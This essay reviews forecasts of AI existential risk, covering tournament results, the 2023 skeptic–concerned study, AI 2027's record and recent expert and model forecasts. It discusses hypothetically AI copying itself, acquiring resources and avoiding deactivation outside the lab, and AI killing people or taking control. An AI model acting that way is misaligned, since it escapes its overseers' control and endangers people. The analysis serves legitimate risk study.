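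This is the anthropic shadow again, and a commenter objected to it on much the same grounds as Thomas. Suppose people toss a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, they may have to paint their blue tile red. Those whose tiles are still blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would predict. Their best estimate of the bias is still the share of heads they saw, because a blue tile is itself evidence that heads are rare. Our survival is likewise evidence against past prophecies of doom. If a thousand independent prophecies had each had a 1% chance of being right, the chance that we would still be here is about 1 in 23,000. These failures count against forecasters who use similar methods to predict similar dangers, but a theologian's mistakes are weak evidence that a computer scientist is mistaken.

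The selection problem also disappears for disasters that leave survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares point to leaded petrol and Chernobyl as dangers that people played down. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, counters with Malthus's prediction of famine and the Y2K computer bug, and recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. A serial doom-monger can still be right, as Shariatmadari notes, but a forecaster who has been wrong before deserves less trust, particularly when the new forecast comes from the same kind of reasoning.

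The other reply is that some warnings failed because people acted. Programmers spent years repairing the date errors behind Y2K. *We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* says that one person probably prevented a nuclear war by defying orders, and that new crops and falling birth rates averted the famines that Malthus's followers expected. The Y2K repairs were a response to a specific warning, but plant breeders had begun developing the new wheat long before Ehrlich published his book. The nuclear case looks like luck, so a forecaster should count it as a near miss rather than a false alarm.

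Past responses offer some reassurance about AI because they show that people often deal with a danger before it gets out of control. But the low rate of disaster reflects those efforts, so it isn't evidence that they are unnecessary. Most of the past dangers also allowed time for trial and error. Plant breeders could try a new variety, watch it fail and plant another the following season. Whether AI developers will have the same opportunity depends on how quickly their systems improve.

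## What happened when forecasters from both sides worked through the question together?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people with opposing views of AI to discuss the risk with each other and then forecast it again, first in a 2022 tournament and then in a smaller 2023 study. Neither side persuaded the other in either case, but the 2023 study gives a better idea of why.

### The 2022 tournament

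In an ordinary forecasting tournament, most questions resolve within months or a few years, so the organizers can reward whoever was right, but they can't do that for a forecast about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on the accuracy of such forecasts comes very slowly, and that it is hard to find short-term events that reliably indicate the long-term outcome.

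The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to get around this. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war or disease. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the questions would cover the next three years, the next ten, and thirty years or more ahead. Participants worked in teams over four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that improved other people's accuracy, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

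A catastrophe meant an event that killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that no more than 5,000 people were left. The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
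| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from a biological weapon | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Experts were gloomier than superforecasters about every danger, and the difference was greatest for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the totals for all causes, and a summary by the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) gives the nuclear and biological figures. The AI figures come from the institute's later study.

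Four months of discussion hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the result would be puzzling if participants were carefully revising their views in light of each other's evidence. They think it makes more sense if people look for support for what they already believe when they face little risk of embarrassment from being proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

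The difference between short- and long-range forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it surpasses people would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging other people's opinions is a clearer mistake, though it may only mean that worried people mostly talk to each other. The short-range results don't show whose long-range forecasts are more trustworthy, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

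Critics had simpler explanations. Scott Alexander, who wrote about the results in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI extinction before and could not absorb them in a couple of months while working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, said that teams commented less as the tournament went on. The term "expert" was also loose, since the institute says it covered graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks along with well-published AI researchers.

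If these critics were right, a smaller group with more time and better-informed advocates should have come closer to agreement.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the institute's attempt at this, in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven skeptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasons well. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

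In this study, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is stricter than the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. A disaster that killed 90% of people would not count if civilization later recovered.

The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this may be the most important century in history, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarize the other's view. The rest of the discussion took place on a private forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

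| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

By the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. The concerned group's median was still more than 150 times the skeptics' median.

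Even the small shift in the concerned group had little to do with the skeptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited the political response to AI as their reason. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and governments and the public were starting to take notice. One participant lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely.

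Another participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arose. The concerned group relied on this record, but the only person who changed their forecast because of it became less worried. One change of mind proves little, but it fits the finding that the extinctions were much more selective than the bare argument implies.

The groups do seem to have understood each other. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and their summaries of the opposing case mostly matched what its supporters had written. Both groups wrote that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be hard, extinction would require many things to go wrong, and the case for it was mostly theoretical. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed an important omission. The skeptics' summary left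 out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in one place and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can summarize an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

### Two ideas of what is normal

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the dispute to beliefs that go beyond AI, mainly the skeptics' expectation that change would be slow and the concerned group's view that more intelligent species often wipe out less intelligent ones. The concerned group therefore thought humanity's prospects would be grim as soon as AI became much more capable than people.

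Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill a species that had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would continue to survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

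The two groups also used base rates differently. Wesley, a concerned participant (all names are aliases), told a skeptic that reference classes were less useful here than usual, and so argued from the details of AI instead. Pascal, also in the concerned group, thought base rates would not help much if AI made the economy grow by 15% a year. Wesley also made the more modest point that different reference classes suggest different priors, which should cast doubt on "extremely confident starting points". This is a good objection to the skeptic who began at 0.0000001%, and it applies equally to anyone who treats the mammoths as the only relevant precedent.

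The skeptics mostly used the past as evidence of delay. Ash said that people often take longer than expected to adopt something completely new. Blake recalled old technologies that were predicted to die out when new ones arrived, but survived because people were attached to them or still found them useful. Blake also compared the concerned group's scenarios to fears about Y2K. When asked for the other side's best arguments, however, Blake wrote that the skeptics were too attached to "irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines". Wesley similarly granted that many reference classes "point hard against" an economic transformation.

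Skeptics drew on animals too. Ash observed that predators choose carefully when to attack, because violence is risky and uses energy. Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach, when most of them live nowhere near people. This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects an AI to set out to exterminate us, but the people who hunted mammoths weren't trying to exterminate them either. Riley, in the concerned group, thought an AI might kill people while taking their energy and materials or building large infrastructure, without caring about their deaths. Teshi pointed to how humans shape most of the Earth's surface more than other mammals do, and thought a far more capable AI would do the same to suit its own aims.

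Teshi also gave the clearest account of how the two groups reasoned. Skeptics used what Teshi called "default-success" reasoning. They listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, estimated the chance of each, and multiplied the chances together. Concerned participants used "default-failure" reasoning, listing the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiplying those chances.

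Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance, the chance of extinction is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. If survival instead requires four things to go right, each with a 95% chance, the chance of survival is about 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of disaster. These results are close to the two groups' final medians, although none of the individual estimates is extreme.

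Both methods can go wrong by leaving out alternatives. A skeptic who multiplies the steps in one story about extinction ignores the other ways it could happen, and a concerned participant who treats every safeguard as essential ignores the ways people might survive without one of them. Each probability also has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, since a world that has failed to control its AI once is more likely to fail again. Doing both calculations is a useful check because the two answers add up to 100% if both are done properly.

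Rosenberg and colleagues inferred participants' starting points from what they wrote and said, and did not test how much those starting points affected the forecasts. They don't know why people differed, but suggest some mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives.

### What could change their minds by 2030?

The study's main task was to find cruxes, or questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of AI risk. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions, one of which concerned economic growth up to 2070. The rest would have answers by 2030.

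The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR is an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median skeptic gave such a finding a 1% chance by the end of 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

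Blake and Yael, the typical pair for this question, started 22.7 percentage points apart.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

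Blake and Yael will disagree more if testers find these abilities, because Yael's estimate will rise much further than Blake's, and less if testers don't find them. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only a point smaller than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the expected reduction at 5.35%.

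If testers did find the abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But a consistent forecaster can't expect to become much more worried. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by their likelihood, so someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later being at 1% or higher. For a similar reason, two people with very different estimates are unlikely to find one question whose answer would bring them into agreement. If they agreed about how likely each answer was and how high the risk would be given that answer, they would already agree about the risk.

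Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. For the skeptics, that meant the tournament's superforecasters raising their median estimate of AI-caused extinction to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it meant at least three of five named safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, saying that their estimates had halved. If that happened, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question would not change their forecasts. One skeptic, Gus, said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their opinion would not necessarily be a reason for Gus to update. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign that important new evidence had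 appeared.

Economic growth was a poor way to settle the argument. The concerned group's median chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%. Yet across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight a lower risk, and four no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. So even if Hanson's growth modes or Roodman's curve correctly predicted explosive growth, these forecasters would still have disagreed about whether it made catastrophe more likely.

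### Is the dispute only about timing?

The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included disasters less extreme than extinction. The question covered AI causing extinction, halving the human population, or making people so miserable that they rated their own lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned, median | Skeptics, median |
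|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The result also means that many of the people the study called skeptics were not complacent. Gus considered a 1% risk high.

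Part of the dispute is clearly about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked them, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

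The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. They expected some important jobs to keep needing people, as driving has despite years of work on self-driving cars. They also expected AI to gain physical abilities more slowly than mental ones. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The skeptics gave this outcome a 20% chance by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 4%. One skeptic, James, said his or her view of the risk would be very different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

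Although the two groups' thousand-year forecasts were similar, they disagreed about how bad things will get. For 2100, the concerned group's median chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction was 12%, compared with the skeptics' 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher chance that human misuse of AI would make people miserable, at 4% to the concerned group's 2%. The thousand-year totals combine both kinds of outcome, so they could be similar even though the groups feared different things.

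The groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant gave this a 32% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. The ratio is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the disagreement is still large, so the skeptics were not just assuming that a few people would survive somewhere remote. They also doubted that an AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill people, and they expected society to respond well to warning signs. Waiting longer would not necessarily bring the groups closer to agreement on either question.

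### Doubts about the study

Rosenberg and colleagues chose the participants for their strong disagreement. The figures of 20% and 0.12% therefore don't represent experts and superforecasters in general, and the gap between them partly reflects this selection. The tournament's 3% and 0.38% are a better guide to ordinary disagreement, despite the doubts about its experts.

With only eleven people in each group, one or two changes of mind could noticeably shift a median. Many of the cruxes were too close to rank reliably. Some forecasts were also unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would react if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents before 2030. After ten minutes of thought, concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe in that case was 37%. After an hour, it was 17%, lower than the group's starting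 median. Participants also predicted their own reactions poorly. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts because of politics before the study ended.

No one has shown that people can forecast this far ahead. The best evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from questions about world affairs that resolve in less than two years. Tetlock and colleagues found that experts could still beat a simple base rate over 25 years on some kinds of question, though with much less accuracy than over short periods. This counts a little against relying on base rates alone, but the two groups were forecasting to 2100, which was 77 years away. Their joint study is therefore better evidence about why people disagree than about which group is right.

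### Who has to argue in more steps?

The concerned group put more trust in multi-step arguments than the skeptics did, but one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought this had little to do with how the two groups prefer to think. Nobody has built an AI more capable than people, cheap technology that could kill millions has never been widely available, and no supply chain has run without human labour. A skeptic can point out that none of this has happened before, while someone who predicts that it will has to explain why the future will be different, which takes more steps.

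Another commenter accepted the explanation but did not think it helped the concerned group. This commenter argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for their length, and that supporters of such an argument should trust it less if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The commenter added that worried researchers have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history. A third commenter asked whether the concerned group reasons this way about everything or only about AI. If only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The study covered only one subject, so it can't rule this out.

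The superforecasters' refusal to change their forecasts is some evidence against the concerned group's case. But they earned their records mostly on short-range questions, where theories about unfamiliar technology seldom matter. Counting the steps in an argument fairly is also hard. Wesley thought the case for extinction was simple: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

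The history of species matters most here. If the relevant precedent is ordinary technological change, the concerned group is predicting a break with the past and needs a long argument to justify it. But disaster is the expected outcome if the precedent is what happened to other animals when humans arrived, and the skeptics then have to explain, step by step, why AI would be different.

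## Which side's forecasts about AI have been more accurate so far?

Nobody can check forecasts about 2100 yet, but participants in the 2022 tournament also made forecasts about the next few years. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

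| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

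The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts on AI progress by about 65 to one. But a single mistake about the pace of language models could have skewed all four forecasts, and the Olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than four to one. Even the experts gave each result less than a 50% chance.

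Neither group was more accurate over all 38 questions. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, for example. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

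The results give some support to forecasting from the past, since individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. But predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI tests, where scores rose sharply in three years.

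More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of progress with what various groups had expected, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI researchers also expected slower progress. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that settles one such problem, Navier–Stokes. The heads of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, found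 that most of his own wrong forecasts had also underestimated progress.

The cautious forecasters have been right about the economy so far. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none.

### Pinker's predictions

Pinker's forecasts have also been too low. In the October 2026 letter that continued their argument about intelligence, Alexander lists three times Pinker doubted that AI would get much better, the first in 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

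The second was in 2022. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at very simple sums, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do these sums.

In 2023, Pinker pointed out that the models of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Whether this forecast was wrong depends on how improvement is measured. METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, also tracks the length of the programming tasks that models can complete, judged by how long a skilled person would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated that this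 length was doubling about every four months, which is fast exponential improvement.

In September, Pinker wrote that he would rather bet on verifiable predictions than on who persuades an audience. In his November essay, he applied that test to Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. When it came out in April 2025, Alexander and his co-authors said that 2027 was their single most likely year. Pinker noted that 2027 was then about six weeks away.

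AI 2027 describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027 and, in the passage Pinker quotes, killing nearly everyone in mid-2030. It is fair to hold the authors to the 2027 date. If AI isn't superintelligent by then, the scenario was too early about AI's abilities, but that wouldn't settle the forecast of extinction. The authors also said in 2025 that their median dates were somewhat later than 2027. A forecaster's most likely year can come well before the median if the forecaster thinks AI might take decades longer.

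### How well has AI 2027 done?

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers for a fairly detailed check, though most of the checking has been self-assessment. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each figure with what happened and estimated in February 2026 that AI was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at about 75% using data to July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

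AI 2027 predicted that the best score on a standard programming test would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, and the gap has since grown. In the scenario, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion a year for that month.

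So the scenario was too fast on most measures, but closer than the superforecasters. Its authors have been less steady about what comes next.

In early 2026 the forecasters' dates were well past 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the most bullish of them, had a median date of late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April he moved that date earlier, to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027. Eli Lifland's median in August was January 2030.

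Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is harder to reach than the coder. It means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

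Their main reason was a report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed was due to AI itself.

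Lifland and colleagues calculate how much AI alone is speeding up progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, then AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, AI reaches that speedup about five months later. Real progress can therefore be behind the scenario on test scores but ahead of it on AI's contribution to progress, which matters more for a forecast that AI will soon be improving AI.

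Both inputs are uncertain, however. 凤凰网 reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. With the same 80%, which is METR's own subjective guess, AI's contribution would be between 1.08 and 2.5 times. Still, the *AI 2027* model was not built to produce this result. Even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026, so in this case the people known for expecting fast progress underestimated it.

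Other prominent pessimists have been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts and counts only the Olympiad gold as a hit. One of the misses is Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The list is anonymous, and its compilers choose the loudest predictions, so the 20% success rate means little. But Hinton's miss should still count in judging his record, just as the trophies should in judging Pinker's.

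### Hanson and Yudkowsky, fifteen years on

The oldest forecasts come from the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In 2023, someone searched about 700 pages of their exchanges and related writing for side predictions that later AI research could test.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts about the world, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
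| Will brain emulations or AI come first? | Emulations, by a little | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can different AIs easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one AI help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on computing power or on algorithms? | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Algorithms | Hanson |
| Will AI need the knowledge humans have built up? | A great deal of it | Little | Unclear |
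| Will progress come from a few deep insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes | Unclear |

The overall verdict was that Hanson had done slightly better, though anything from a tie to a clear win was plausible. His method also counted in his favor, because he had relied on ideas from economics, such as that competing designs tend to converge, which had already led to successful predictions. Yudkowsky had relied on his own reading of human evolution.

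That supports the outside view, but it comes from one person's judgment of a handful of items, and readers disputed several of them. One reader thought Yudkowsky had been more accurate on the third question, since developers mostly train each new AI from scratch. Another pointed out that people transfer abilities between language models by training one on another's output.

Three of the items look different in December 2026. The first is emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but AI can do a large share of skilled mental work, so Yudkowsky is now much more clearly ahead on that question.

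It is now harder to say which side was right about computing power. Yudkowsky once guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, and nothing since has made that look likely. But by Alexander's estimates, better algorithms have lately contributed almost as much to AI progress each year as the growth in computing power. METR also thought that a change in the growth rate of training compute could not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though 凤凰网 notes that the public version of METR's report leaves out the evidence.

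Yudkowsky and Hanson each now have some evidence for their views on how much AI depends on human knowledge. In 2023 the main evidence for Yudkowsky was AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the game of Go without studying human games, and the main evidence for Hanson was that language models had to read an enormous amount of human writing. Those models have since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. They needed human knowledge first, as Hanson expected, but quickly went beyond it, which fits Yudkowsky's view. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof much as it can check who won a game of Go.

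These changes remove most of Hanson's lead. They also leave out the main question of the debate, whether one AI would suddenly improve itself far beyond everyone else. If METR is right, AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Yudkowsky said it would. But this is still closer to what Hanson described, because the speedup is less than twofold, it is happening inside a company full of human researchers, and OpenAI has models of similar strength.

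### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

The most useful crux from the 2023 study was whether, by the end of 2030, testers such as METR would find that leading models could survive and spread on their own outside the lab. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance.

METR's November report doesn't settle the question. An AI might do most of the research at Anthropic and still depend on the company for every computer it runs on, while a much weaker one might rent a server and hide there. The report does suggest that a positive finding before the deadline is more likely. Four years is a long time at the present pace of progress, and a skeptic who chose 1% in 2023 because progress seemed slow now has a reason to choose a higher probability.

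For the skeptics, another crux was whether superforecasters would raise their median estimate of AI-caused extinction to at least 5%. In May and June 2026, the institute's standing panel of experts gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100. That doesn't meet the condition, because the

 panel consists of different people and they were forecasting a milder outcome.

Paul Christiano has become more worried about the near future, whereas the concerned group would have been reassured if several safety researchers, including him, had halved their estimates of the chance of doom. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) says he once put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at "50/50". In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control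 of AI catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term". He may simply expect human-level AI sooner than he did, but that would not reassure the concerned group either.

### What do forecasters say now?

The newest forecasts come from the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. It takes the median forecast of four leading AI models and is updated regularly. Philip Tetlock is one of the people behind it. The table compares the launch figures, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), with the expert panel's. The models forecast a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the immediate cause. The panel answered a similar question.

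| Forecasters | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models, median | 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

In October, Harford reported the models' forecasts as less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The 2050 figure is lower than the one at launch, perhaps because he looked at the dashboard on a different day. The four models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

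In 2022, participants in the tournament forecast nearly the same outcome. The experts gave it a 12% chance of happening by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 2.13%. The models' forecasts are now close to the experts', and the new panel's fall between the two groups'.

The institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on its standard set of questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals the best humans on ordinary questions, but says researchers still need to learn how much the skill declines on unusual ones. The same doubt applies to superforecasters. The models were also trained on much of what people have written about AI risk, so their agreement with one group of humans is not independent support for that group's view.

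AI researchers gave higher figures when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 of them in 2024. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. His account gives no deadline for that outcome, which includes futures where everyone survives but people permanently lose control, so the figure can't be compared with a forecast of mass death by 2050. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. A person could want that whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%, so this result isn't a forecast.

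Christiano's September warning, reported by Chivers, is the hardest to compare with the rest. A "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 30%, "very near term" doesn't specify a date, and people could lose control of AI without most of them dying. The warning conflicts with the models' estimate of 0.47% by 2030 only if he means a fairly high probability and expects a loss of control to kill a great many people quickly.

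### Why the record on capabilities doesn't settle the risk

People who worry about AI have mostly been more accurate about how fast it would improve. An estimate of extinction risk depends on at least two things, the chance that very capable AI arrives by a certain date and the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Test scores and Olympiad medals are evidence about the first, so accurate forecasts of them don't show that the same people are right about extinction.

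The 2023 study shows that the first part can explain little. The skeptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all important mental work by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their 0.12% estimate would rise to about 0.13%.

*AI 2027* is a second example. Kokotajlo and Alexander wrote the same scenario, with the same dates, but Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at between 20% and 33%, and says Kokotajlo puts it at about 80%. The scenario's accuracy therefore can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. The tournament's results didn't show who is right about extinction either, since people with better short-range scores were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

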